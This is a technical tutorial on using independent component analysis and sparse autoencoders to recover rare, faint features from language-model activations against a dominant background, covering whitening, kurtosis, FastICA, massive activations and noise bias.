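# Recovering rare and faint features under a dominant background: independent component analysis and sparse dictionaries on neural activations

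## Mixtures, rare features and dominant backgrounds

A language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. Interpretability researchers usually work on the assumption that each vector is a sum of contributions from many properties of the text, called features, that each feature contributes along its own direction, and that most features contribute nothing on any given token. To interpret a vector, they try to separate it into these contributions. Two methods for doing so are independent component analysis (ICA), which comes from work on separating mixed signals, and sparse dictionary learning, which interpretability researchers use in the form of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

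Rare features are hard to recover because they carry almost none of the variance in the activations, so a method that accounts for as much variance as possible gains almost nothing by finding them. Yet a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand may matter a great deal to someone auditing a model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, compare such features to dark matter in astronomy and list detecting deception among the uses that depend on them. They cite an earlier, very large dictionary that had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops and street intersections.

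### The mixing model

Independent component analysis and sparse dictionary methods both start from x = As + n, where x is the observed vector, A is the mixing matrix, s lists the unknown source values, and n is noise. If aᵢ is the i-th column of A, then x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + n, so each source contributes its own column of A, scaled by the source's value.

The standard example in signal separation is a room where several people talk at once while several microphones record. The vector x holds the microphone readings at one instant, s holds the sound each speaker is making, and each column of A lists how loudly one speaker reaches each microphone. The task is to work out both A and s from the recordings alone.

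In a language model, x is a vector from the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this stream as a shared communication channel in which each token has one vector, and every component of the model reads from that vector and adds its output back. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Features correspond to the speakers, and the vector's coordinates (768 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in research) correspond to the microphones.

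The architecture adds block outputs together. Treating activations as a sum of features, each along a fixed direction, requires a further assumption. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) presents this assumption as a way of thinking about networks, and the main evidence for it is that linear probes and linear edits often work.

The two readings differ most in how many sources there are. Most of the classical theory assumes as many sources as sensors, which Nadal, Korutcheva and Aires call "optimistic" in *Blind source separation in the presence of weak sources*. A language model with 768-dimensional activations presumably represents far more than 768 properties of text. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, a name introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, so some feature directions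 must overlap, and a measurement along one of them picks up a little of the others.

Two randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A feature firing at amplitude 10 therefore leaks about 0.36 into the reading of an unrelated feature. If a hundred such features fire together, with leaks of random sign, the total grows to about 3.6. Superposition is therefore workable only if few features fire at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, likewise explains that in trained toy models, sparse features keep the interference rare and small, and a nonlinear decoder can then suppress it, though this also shrinks the values the decoder reads out.

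### Rare is not the same as faint

We can describe a feature that is either on or off by its prevalence p, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and its amplitude a, the size of its contribution when it is active. A feature is rare if p is small and faint if a is small relative to the background in the feature's own direction, and it can be either one without the other.

A feature's energy is its mean squared contribution to the data, which is pa² for an on/off feature with prevalence p and amplitude a. Signal-separation papers often use only this quantity or its square root. Nadal and colleagues rescale every source to unit variance and every column of the mixing matrix to unit length, and call the leftover factor the source's "strength". For a rare on/off feature, this strength is very nearly √(pa²). A feature with ten times the amplitude and a hundredth of the prevalence is therefore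 about as strong, so a source described as "weak" in that literature may be rare, faint or both.

The two cases differ in the shape of their distributions. The standard measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which for a quantity z with mean μ and variance σ² equals E[(z − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3, where E denotes an average over the data. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is almost always near zero but occasionally jumps. For a rare feature that is on with probability p and amplitude a, the numerator is about pa⁴ and the denominator about (pa²)², so the excess kurtosis is about 1/p. The amplitude cancels, so the kurtosis of a feature by itself depends only on how rare the feature is.

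The data contain a feature plus everything else along its direction. The fourth cumulant, which is the excess kurtosis before dividing by σ⁴, is convenient for such sums because the fourth cumulants of independent contributions add, and a Gaussian contributes zero. A rare feature that is on with probability p and amplitude a contributes about pa⁴, so its contribution, unlike its excess kurtosis, depends strongly on amplitude.

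### Whitening, ICA and sparse dictionaries

Whitening is a change of coordinates that leaves the data uncorrelated, with unit variance in every direction. It subtracts the mean, finds the principal axes, and divides the data along each axis by the standard deviation there. Data along an axis with variance 10,000 shrink by a factor of 100, and data along an axis with variance 0.01 grow by a factor of 10. This stops high-variance directions from dominating merely because of their scale. It also amplifies everything in the low-variance directions, and Nadal and colleagues warn of numerical trouble when very weak sources produce very small eigenvalues. Whitening does not make a feature stand out from background in the same direction, because it scales both by the same factor.

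ICA starts from whitened data and looks for directions along which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian, so a strongly non-Gaussian projection probably comes mostly from one source (under conditions on the sources and the noise). The usual algorithm, FastICA, keeps its directions at right angles in the whitened space, so it returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, even if the model has more features. Each component has a read direction, which extracts its score from the data, and a write direction, along which it enters the data. The two generally differ, because reading one component cleanly means cancelling the others that overlap with it. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) fitted FastICA to a million activations per layer in GPT-2 Small and two newer models. It stores the read and write directions as separate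 matrices, and the write matrix is the pseudoinverse of the read matrix.

A sparse dictionary drops the limit on the number of directions. Muhamed and colleagues write the model as x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where x₀ is a constant offset, the dᵢ are unit-length directions far more numerous than the dimensions of x, and the coefficients fᵢ(x) are non-negative and mostly zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that produces such a description. Its encoder computes the coefficients, its decoder holds the directions, and it is trained to reconstruct x accurately from few active units. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and the average number of latents active on one input is the dictionary's L0. Because the directions need not be orthogonal, this model suits superposition better than ICA's does, but it takes much more data to train. Liu and Han put the training data for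 the public Gemma Scope dictionaries at 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE.

### What the background consists of

The background is everything in the data other than the feature being sought, and it is dominant when it has far more variance than that feature. In language models, the background's components are fairly well studied, and little of it resembles unstructured noise.

Part of the dominant background is a large constant offset that all tokens share, and it can hide differences in content. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average vector favoured. All three gave the same list, headed by "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the overall mean, fantasy gave "enchanted" and sports gave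 "victorious". In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the mean vector in a deep layer of a small Qwen3 model was almost parallel to the most dominant direction of the data, with a cosine near 0.99, and that the offset generally grew during training.

Subtracting the mean removes this part. Cao and colleagues also report that the individual coordinates look much closer to Gaussian afterwards. This is only weak support for modelling the remainder as Gaussian noise, because each coordinate mixes contributions from many features and would look roughly Gaussian even if the space were full of rare, spiky features along other directions.

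Centring does not remove the massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as single entries that exceed 100 in magnitude and are around a thousand or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state for a short sentence contained at most four among some 40,000 entries. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. Massive activations sit in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens; in GPT-2 they occur only at the first token of the text. They also barely vary, so they are in effect constants. When they were replaced with their average values, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on a set of standard tasks stayed at 68.9%, but setting them to zero reduced it to 36.8%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write the extreme values, the additive stream carries them through the middle of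 the network, and late blocks cancel them by writing near-opposite values.

A few such tokens can distort the statistics of a whole dataset. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first-position vector in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B has a length of about 593, roughly 14 times the typical length at later positions. In documents of 1,024 tokens, if every other vector has a squared length of 1, the first contributes 14² = 196 and the rest contribute 1,023. The first vector therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total squared length, all of it along one direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that as the massive activation grows, the share of the data's total squared length that lies along a single direction approaches one.

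Massive activations make it harder to find rare features by kurtosis, because they are also rare and very large and so score highly on the measures defined above. Liu and Han rescale every activation vector to unit length before whitening to limit the influence of tokens with massive activations.

Other directions have high variance across ordinary tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models with 768-dimensional activations, including GPT-2, and found between one and five "rogue dimensions" whose values lie far from zero and vary disproportionately. After they deleted the top three dimensions, the cosine similarities of random token pairs in GPT-2's last layer accounted for only 23% of the variance in the original similarities. The rogue dimensions correlate with absolute position and punctuation, and *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers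 Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links similar outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occurred in the training text. These outlier dimensions are distinct from massive activations. Using a definition from earlier work, Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations.

Timkey and van Schijndel also ablated dimensions one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most. Variance is therefore a poor guide to a feature's importance to the model, which is the best reason to look for low-variance features.

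Rare features share the activation space with features that are active much of the time. SAEs trained on language models contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and for a while it was unclear whether these were accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents, but dense latents still appeared when they repeated the procedure with an equal number of ordinary latents. The density therefore comes from the activations. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, others track parts of speech, and others help regulate the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A model needs that kind of information on nearly every token.

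### Three features to follow

Later sections return to a small example with one million tokens and activations in 768 dimensions. The background is Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, which is roughly what centring, removing outliers and whitening aim to produce. Real backgrounds are harder to work with. Three on/off features, A, B and C, are added to this background, each along its own direction.

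| Feature | Prevalence p | Amplitude a | Active tokens in a million | Energy pa² | Fourth cumulant, about pa⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare but strong | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B: more common, faint | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C: rare and faint | 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A and B have the same energy. Each raises the variance along its direction from 1 to 1.01 and contributes about one part in 77,000 of the total variance across the 768 dimensions. A criterion based only on squared error therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Their fourth cumulants, however, differ by a factor of a hundred. The data projected onto A's direction have an excess kurtosis of about 1, which is easy to distinguish from a Gaussian, compared with about 0.01 for B's direction. C is as rare as A and has the same excess kurtosis on its own, near 10,000, but the data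 projected onto C's direction have an excess kurtosis of only 0.0001.

Knowing a feature's direction exactly may not be enough to tell which tokens it fires on. For A, it is enough: the reading on active tokens is around 10, give or take 1, so a threshold at 5 catches practically all hundred of them and lets through, on average, less than one background token in the million. With C's direction known equally well, a threshold at 1 catches about 50 of its hundred active tokens, along with nearly 159,000 tokens on which C is inactive.

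## When independent component analysis can isolate a weak source

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover even a very weak source if there is no noise and the mixture meets a few conditions. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, date the first separating networks to 1985, when their inventors knew little about why they worked. Pierre Comon explained why in the early 1990s. His 1994 paper, *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes its outputs as statistically independent as possible. Comon's separability theorem gives the conditions under which those outputs are the original sources, and none of these conditions involves the strength of a source.

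### The separability theorem

Without noise, the mixing model is x = As. An algorithm computes a separating matrix W and outputs y = Wx. Then y = Ms, where M = WA, so the entries of M are the weights of each source in each output. Separation has succeeded if every row and column of M has exactly one nonzero entry.

The theorem assumes that A is square and invertible, that the sources are mutually independent, that none is constant, and that at most one is Gaussian. If M is invertible and every pair of outputs is independent, then M must have the form just described, and each output is one source up to a scale factor.

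The proof depends on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. It concerns two weighted sums, v₁ = Σaᵢuᵢ and v₂ = Σbᵢuᵢ, of independent random variables u₁, …, u_N. If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. So a non-Gaussian source that contributes to two outputs makes them dependent, and an algorithm can detect the dependence.

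For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but dependent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2 or −2. If s₁ and s₂ are instead independent Gaussians with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, so we cannot tell from the data that they are mixtures.

Pavan and Miranda also outline why only Gaussians behave this way. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(iωu), and for independent variables characteristic functions multiply, so their logarithms add. Writing Ψ for the logarithm, independence of v₁ and v₂ requires

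Ψ_v₁(ω₁) + Ψ_v₂(ω₂) = Σ Ψ_uᵢ(aᵢω₁ + bᵢω₂).

The left side has no terms that mix ω₁ with ω₂, so all such terms on the right must cancel. When every uᵢ appears in both sums and no two appear in the same proportions, these terms cancel only if the functions on the right are polynomials. Only Gaussian variables and constants have a polynomial log-characteristic function.

### What fails without each condition

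**Gaussian sources.** Two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data don't determine the rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in classical factor analysis and explains that non-Gaussianity removes it. Sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian are still a problem in finite samples. In *Quantifying identifiability*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied Gaussian sources with a small non-Gaussian contamination. The results suggest that if the contamination shrinks as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, the data determine the mixing matrix A only up to the product AAᵀ, which the covariance already gives.

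The limit of one Gaussian source matters only when the goal is to recover every source. A non-Gaussian source can enter just one of the independent outputs, however many Gaussian sources there are. Independent outputs are also uncorrelated, which forces M to be orthogonal apart from scaling, so an output that contains all of one source contains nothing else. Feature A from the running example can therefore be separable even though the background fills all 768 dimensions with Gaussian variation. In that case, ICA isolates A together with the Gaussian background along A's direction, but it cannot separate the remaining Gaussian directions from one another. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, prove that the split between a non-Gaussian subspace and the Gaussian rest is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian subspace is as small as possible.

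Independent component analysis cannot separate two sources that always occur together in fixed proportion. If s₂ = 2s₁, their joint contribution is s₁(a₁ + 2a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the directions of the two sources. This is identical to the contribution of a single source with direction a₁ + 2a₂, so no method that uses only the data can split it.

ICA can fail to separate two sources that switch on together, even if their sizes vary independently when they are active. Suppose both are active on the same 1% of tokens, and on those tokens their values are independent standard Gaussians. The sources are uncorrelated, and each is strongly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 297. But the active tokens form a round cloud in the plane of the two sources, so every direction in that plane has the same excess kurtosis, and ICA cannot identify the two true directions.

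*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources of this general kind, where knowing the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of another but may change its spread. The mixing matrix is still identifiable if the sources are sufficiently general, but non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to guarantee it. A more cautious approach is independent subspace analysis, which allows dependence within a group of sources and assumes independence only between groups (*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, 2024). According to *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, the key condition for separating the groups is that none of them splits further into independent parts. For the two sources that switch on together, this method can find the plane they span but not their individual axes within it.

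**More sources than dimensions.** A read direction isolates a source only if it is orthogonal to the columns of all the other sources. With three sources in a plane, any two non-parallel columns span the plane, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. It may still be possible to estimate the columns themselves, as overcomplete ICA aims to do. Finding the mixing matrix A and recovering the sources s are then different problems, and Eriksson and Koivunen (2004) prove a separate theorem for each in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*.

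**Nonlinear mixing.** Independence is a much weaker constraint when the mixing can be nonlinear. We can stretch each of two independent continuous sources until it has a standard Gaussian distribution, then rotate every point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The two new coordinates are still independent Gaussians, yet each depends on both sources. Proofs of identifiability therefore restrict the type of nonlinearity. For example, *Blind Identifiability of Class of Nonlinear Instantaneous ICA Models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2002) covers nonlinear functions that satisfy an addition theorem.

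### Order, sign and scale

Even when every condition holds, the data do not determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Multiplying a source by 1,000 and dividing its column of A by 1,000 leaves x unchanged. Amari and Cichocki (1998), in *Adaptive Blind Signal Processing*, regard this as a minor loss because a signal's waveform contains most of the information people want.

For rare features, the sign is usually easy to determine, because the long tail of the distribution shows which side is active. The missing order causes more trouble. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of greatest variance and ranks them by variance, but ICA has no built-in ranking, so someone looking for a rare feature has to sort hundreds of components by some other measure, such as kurtosis.

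The ambiguity of scale also explains why the theorem has no condition on source strength. A weak source is one with a short column in A, and an invertible matrix stays invertible when one of its columns is scaled down.

### FastICA step by step

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) call FastICA one of the most efficient practical algorithms for ICA. It centres and whitens the data, then rotates them.

**Whitening** replaces the centred vector x with z = D^(−1/2)Eᵀx, where E and D hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Because the scale of each source is ambiguous, we can give every source unit variance, and then z = Qs for some orthogonal matrix Q. In 768 dimensions, a general mixing matrix has 589,824 free parameters and an orthogonal one has 294,528, so whitening cuts the number left to estimate by about half.

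The **rotation** step finds Q. Whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so correlations cannot identify Q. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) shows why the algorithm should look for non-Gaussian projections instead. Under linear transformations, the mutual information between the outputs, which is the ideal measure of their dependence, splits into a correlation term and a non-Gaussianity term. Whitening removes the correlation term, so the most independent outputs are those with the greatest total non-Gaussianity.

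FastICA measures non-Gaussianity with a contrast function, classically excess kurtosis. Projecting the data z onto a unit vector w gives y = wᵀz, which is a mixture of the sources, y = Σqᵢsᵢ with Σqᵢ² = 1. The excess kurtosis of y is Σqᵢ⁴κᵢ, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i. For two sources with the same positive excess kurtosis, this sum peaks when y is either source alone and falls to half that value for an even mixture, where q₁² = q₂² = ½.

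To climb to a peak, the algorithm repeats the update

w ← E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w

and rescales w to unit length each time. In source coordinates, this update replaces each qᵢ with κᵢqᵢ³. If two sources have equal kurtosis and w starts with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio between the weights goes from 1.33 to 2.4, then to 13, then to about 2,400. Three steps are enough to isolate the first source almost completely.

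Rarity makes a source easier to isolate. A source active on one token in ten thousand has κ near 10,000, so its weight grows much faster than that of an ordinary source with κ near 3, and the algorithm converges to the rare source from most starting points. This holds for exact averages over noise-free data. With a finite sample, the estimate of a rare source's kurtosis depends on a handful of tokens.

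The other common contrast is the average of log cosh(y), compared with its value for a Gaussian. The corresponding update is

w ← E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)]w.

The two contrasts differ in how much weight they give large values. Going from y = 1 to y = 10 multiplies y⁴ by 10,000 but multiplies log cosh(y) by only about 21. Hyvärinen shows in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can serve as the basis for a contrast, so we can choose one that is robust against outliers. This robustness has a drawback here, because a rare, strong feature such as A looks very much like a set of outliers. By giving large values less weight, the log-cosh contrast protects the estimate from a few massive activations but also reduces A's influence.

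To find several components, FastICA optimizes several vectors w. It keeps them orthogonal either by finding them one at a time and removing each one's overlap with the earlier ones, or by orthogonalizing them all together after each update. Multiplying the rotation formed by the final vectors by the whitening matrix gives the read directions.

### Without noise, weakness does no harm

Suppose two sensors record two independent, non-Gaussian sources with unit variance:

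x₁ = s₁ + 0.001s₂
x₂ = s₁

Both sensors record almost only s₁, and s₂ accounts for one two-millionth of the total variance. But s₂ is still easy to recover, because 1,000(x₁ − x₂) equals s₂. The weak source has a short write direction, (0.001, 0), and a correspondingly long read direction, (1000, −1000).

FastICA finds this read direction without knowing the mixing matrix. The covariance matrix of the two sensors has eigenvalues of about 2 and 0.0000005. Whitening divides the data along the minor axis by the square root of the smaller eigenvalue, which multiplies them by about 1,414 and brings s₂ up to unit variance. The whitened coordinates are then roughly s₁ + 0.0005s₂ and s₂ − 0.0005s₁, so the rotation stage only has to turn them by 0.03 degrees.

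If s₂ is instead as strong as s₁, so that x₁ = s₁ + s₂, the eigenvalues become 2.62 and 0.38, and after whitening the sources are 32 degrees away from the coordinate axes. In both cases, the whitened cloud is the joint distribution of s₁ and s₂ rotated by some angle, and only the angle differs. Any method whose result doesn't depend on that rotation will therefore recover s₂ equally well from either mixture.

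This property is called equivariance. It is easiest to see in the algorithm of Amari and Cichocki, which updates the separating matrix by

W ← W + η[I − φ(y)yᵀ]W,

where η is a small step size and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each output. Multiplying on the right by A turns this into an update for M = WA:

M ← M + η[I − φ(y)yᵀ]M.

Since y = Ms, the mixing matrix no longer appears in the rule, though it still affects the initial value of M. Amari and Cichocki conclude that even when sources contribute very little, "there is no problem for recovering them".

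The qualification about noise is essential. If each sensor in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001, the read direction for s₂ amplifies it to a standard deviation of 1.4, larger than the source itself. Koldovský and Tichavský (2006), in *Methods of Fair Comparison of Performance of Linear ICA Techniques*, point out that many common ICA criteria lose equivariance altogether when there is noise. Nadal and colleagues use information theory to reach a similar result for a network that separates sources by passing on as much information as possible. Without input noise, all sources play the same role, whatever their strength. With a little input noise, each source loses an amount of information proportional to 1/η², where η here is the source's strength. If two sources have the same distribution but one is a thousand times weaker, the weaker one loses a million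 times as much information.

### How dimension reduction deletes the weak source

Limited numerical precision is a practical obstacle even when the recording is perfect. Nadal and colleagues consider N sources, m with strength around 1 and the rest with a much smaller strength, of order ε. They show that the N − m smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are of order ε², so a source weaker by a factor of a thousand produces an eigenvalue smaller by a factor of a million. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so an eigenvalue of 0.0000005 computed from matrix entries near 1 is barely above the rounding error. The bfloat16 format, in which many language models run, keeps fewer than three. In that format x₁ and x₂ would usually round to the same number, which would erase s₂ before the analysis began.

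Nadal and colleagues recommend projecting the data onto the m largest principal components before running ICA. They calculate that, up to corrections of order ε², these components span the same space as the strong sources would alone. The part of the weak sources that remains in that space acts as a small noise on the strong ones, and it affects the information the network transmits only at order ε⁴.

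They tested this on components from an earlier ICA of natural images. They made 20 of the 144 components a hundred times stronger, built new images from the altered set, and kept only the 20 largest principal components. ICA then recovered the 20 strong components in much less computing time. The recovered components were slightly smoothed because the discarded directions held the high spatial frequencies.

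This works well for recovering strong sources, but it removes the information needed to recover a weak one. The read direction of a weak source has to be orthogonal to the column of every strong source, or the strong sources will swamp the reading. It therefore lies almost entirely outside the space that the strong sources span, and the projection discards everything outside that space. Part of the weak source may survive, but only the part that overlaps with strong sources. In the two-sensor example, keeping one principal component leaves only s₁ + 0.0005s₂, and no later step can separate the two sources from that single number.

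Analysts routinely reduce dimensions, for instance by keeping enough components to account for 99% of the variance, but this can discard a detectable feature such as A. Suppose that before whitening, A's direction is a principal axis along which the background has a variance of 0.01, while a few other axes have a variance of 10,000. If A adds 1 to its axis whenever it is active, it stands ten standard deviations above its local background. Whitening would preserve that contrast, and the projection would have an excess kurtosis of about 1. The 99% rule drops the axis because it depends only on variance, not on how far the feature stands out from the background. The same rule would keep a feature that lies along one of the high-variance axes, even though that feature would be much harder to detect.

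Nadal and colleagues say that which part of a signal matters depends on the application. Their result also suggests the opposite procedure for finding weak sources, which is to keep the smallest principal components and discard the largest. In the two-sensor example, the smallest component is s₂ with only 0.0005 of s₁ mixed in. The procedure works only if the noise is smaller than the weak source, because noise is most prominent in the smallest components.

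The table brings these cases together, assuming enough data and sufficient numerical precision.

| What one wants to isolate | Can ICA do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An independent, non-Gaussian source that stands well above the noise after whitening | Yes | Its projection is more non-Gaussian than any mixture near it |
| The same source among many Gaussian ones | Yes, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed | A non-Gaussian source can enter only one of several independent outputs |
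| A non-Gaussian source far weaker than the others | Only if noise is absent or much weaker still | Whitening restores its variance but amplifies noise equally |
| A weak source after projection onto the largest principal components | No | The projection removes its read direction |
| Two or more Gaussian sources | No, only the space they span | Every rotation of them fits the data equally well |
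| All sources, when they outnumber the dimensions | No | No read direction can cancel all the others |
| Sources that always occur together in fixed proportion | No | They enter the data along a single combined direction |
| Sources that always occur together but vary separately in size | Often only as a group | They are dependent, and non-Gaussianity may not single out their directions |

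## How residual bias arises in the recovered source

A component recovered from real data usually differs from the true source because it includes some of the background or lacks part of the source. Residual bias is systematic error of this kind. Noise, missing sources and genuine dependence between sources cause errors that remain however much data there is. Chance correlations cause errors that shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so collecting more tokens reduces only these errors.

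The read and write directions can also have very different errors. ICA can give an accurate score for a weak source and still estimate a write direction that points halfway towards a strong source.

### Additive noise

With noise, whitening no longer brings a weak source up to unit variance, because it scales the source and the noise together. Suppose a source has variance q and excess kurtosis κ, and Gaussian noise along the same direction has variance σ². The fourth cumulant of their sum is κq², since the noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing by the squared total variance gives

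excess kurtosis of the sum = κ(q/(q + σ²))².

Feature A from the running example has q/σ² = 0.01, which makes the factor that multiplies κ about one ten-thousandth. The feature's excess kurtosis therefore falls from nearly 10,000 to about 1 in the data.

The formula also shows which read direction ICA finds. The kurtosis of a projection rises with its ratio of source variance to noise variance, so with one non-Gaussian source in Gaussian noise, the most non-Gaussian projection is the one with the best signal-to-noise ratio. Its read vector is C⁻¹a, where a is the source's direction and C is the covariance of the data. Up to scale, this is the minimum-mean-square-error (MMSE) filter, the linear filter whose output has the smallest average squared distance from the source. Multiplying the read vector by C gives back a, so in this simple case the write direction is correct despite the noise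 if there is enough data, although the score remains noisy.

With several non-Gaussian sources, noise also shifts the directions. Loesch and Yang (2011), in *On the Relation Between ICA and MMSE Based Source Separation*, calculate the shift for weak noise with covariance σ²R_v. They write R = A⁻¹R_vA⁻ᵀ, so σ²R is the covariance of the noise that remains after applying the true inverse A⁻¹. To first order in σ², the three separating matrices are:

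W_inverse = A⁻¹
W_MMSE = (I − σ²R)A⁻¹
W_ICA = (I − σ²M⊙R)A⁻¹

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and M depends on the shapes of the source distributions. The off-diagonal entries of M control how much of one source leaks into another's output. For two sources with the same Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, these entries are 0.67, so the ICA filter lies two-thirds of the way from the inverse to the MMSE filter. The entries approach 1 as the sources become more non-Gaussian.

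ICA moves away from the true inverse because noise makes the inverse's outputs dependent. In Loesch and Yang's example, each of two sensors records one source at full strength and the other at half strength, with independent noise of equal variance. The true inverse removes all interference between the sources, but both of its outputs use both sensors, so the noise in the two outputs has a correlation of −0.8. Letting a little of each source into the other's output offsets this dependence and allows less extreme weights on the sensors, which reduces the noise. At σ² = 0.01, the MMSE filter's output for the first source contains about 1.7% of the second.

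This biases the estimate of the mixing matrix but improves the scores. At σ² = 0.1, the true inverse has a mean squared error 35% above the minimum for a linear filter. For Laplacian sources, ICA's error is only 2 or 3% above that minimum, according to Loesch and Yang's formula.

The derivation assumes smooth source distributions, unlimited data and noise that is weak compared with every source. It therefore does not apply to feature A, whose variance is a hundredth of the background's.

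FastICA also keeps its directions at right angles after whitening, even though noise makes the whitened source directions non-orthogonal. Loesch and Yang note that this constraint reduces the quality of separation. In their two-sensor example, the whitened source directions are about 82 degrees apart at σ² = 0.1.

The problem is worse for faint features in a dominant background, because the background almost entirely determines the whitening transform. If the background has equal variance in every direction, two faint features whose directions are 50 degrees apart are still about 50 degrees apart after whitening, so no pair of orthogonal components can match both.

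Dropping the orthogonality constraint does not solve this. Suppose the two features have the same fourth cumulant and their directions are an angle φ apart. The kurtosis of a projection at angle θ from the first feature is proportional to cos⁴θ + cos⁴(φ − θ). If φ is 60 degrees or less, this has a single peak halfway between the features, so ICA finds one merged feature. At 75 degrees there are two peaks, each about 1 degree from the true direction. Random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so merging is mainly a risk for features with related meanings, if the model represents them along similar directions.

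### Corrections that use the noise covariance

If the noise covariance Σ is known, subtracting it from C before whitening removes much of this bias. Whitening with (C − Σ)^(−1/2) makes the source directions orthogonal again. The noise is still in the data, however, so the FastICA update needs a correction as well. With a nonlinearity g and whitened noise covariance Σ_z, the update becomes

w ← E[z g(wᵀz)] − (I + Σ_z)w E[g′(wᵀz)].

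For Gaussian noise, the term containing Σ_z exactly cancels the noise's contribution to the first average. Loesch and Yang credit Douglas, Cichocki and Amari with introducing, in 1998, measures to reduce noise bias.

The fourth cumulant needs no correction for Gaussian noise, but it is sensitive to outliers. Gaussian moments, which use a Gaussian density φ_c with standard deviation c as the contrast function, are more robust. Averaging φ_c(s + noise) over Gaussian noise with variance v gives φ_d(s), where d² = c² + v, so noise has the same effect as widening the density. Averaging the narrower φ_c over the noisy scores therefore estimates the average of φ_d over the clean ones. This requires v, the noise variance along the current read direction w, which is wᵀΣ_zw.

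Both corrections assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the sources. They also need an accurate Σ, and for weak sources it must be extremely accurate. The total variance along A's direction is 1.01, of which the background contributes 1. Overestimating the background variance by 1% would leave no variance for A, and a larger overestimate would make the corrected variance negative.

With a million independent samples of a 768-dimensional background whose true variance is 1 in every direction, sampling error alone spreads the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance from about 0.95 to 1.06. Subtracting the true background covariance from this estimate would leave many negative eigenvalues, so the corrected matrix would have no real inverse square root.

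Even a perfect correction removes only the bias. A's score would still contain background variation with a standard deviation of 1.

### Omitted and dependent sources

A method can also fail because the mixture contains more sources than the method can cancel. Astronomers have studied this problem in the internal linear combination (ILC) method, which they use to map the cosmic microwave background (CMB), faint radiation left over from the early universe. Emission from our galaxy covers the CMB in every frequency channel. In suitable units, the CMB contributes equally to every channel, so its write direction is known to be a = (1, 1, …, 1). ILC requires the channel weights to sum to 1, which preserves the CMB, and chooses the weights that minimise the variance of the result. The solution is w = C⁻¹a/(aᵀC⁻¹a), which is the MMSE filter rescaled to pass the CMB at full size.

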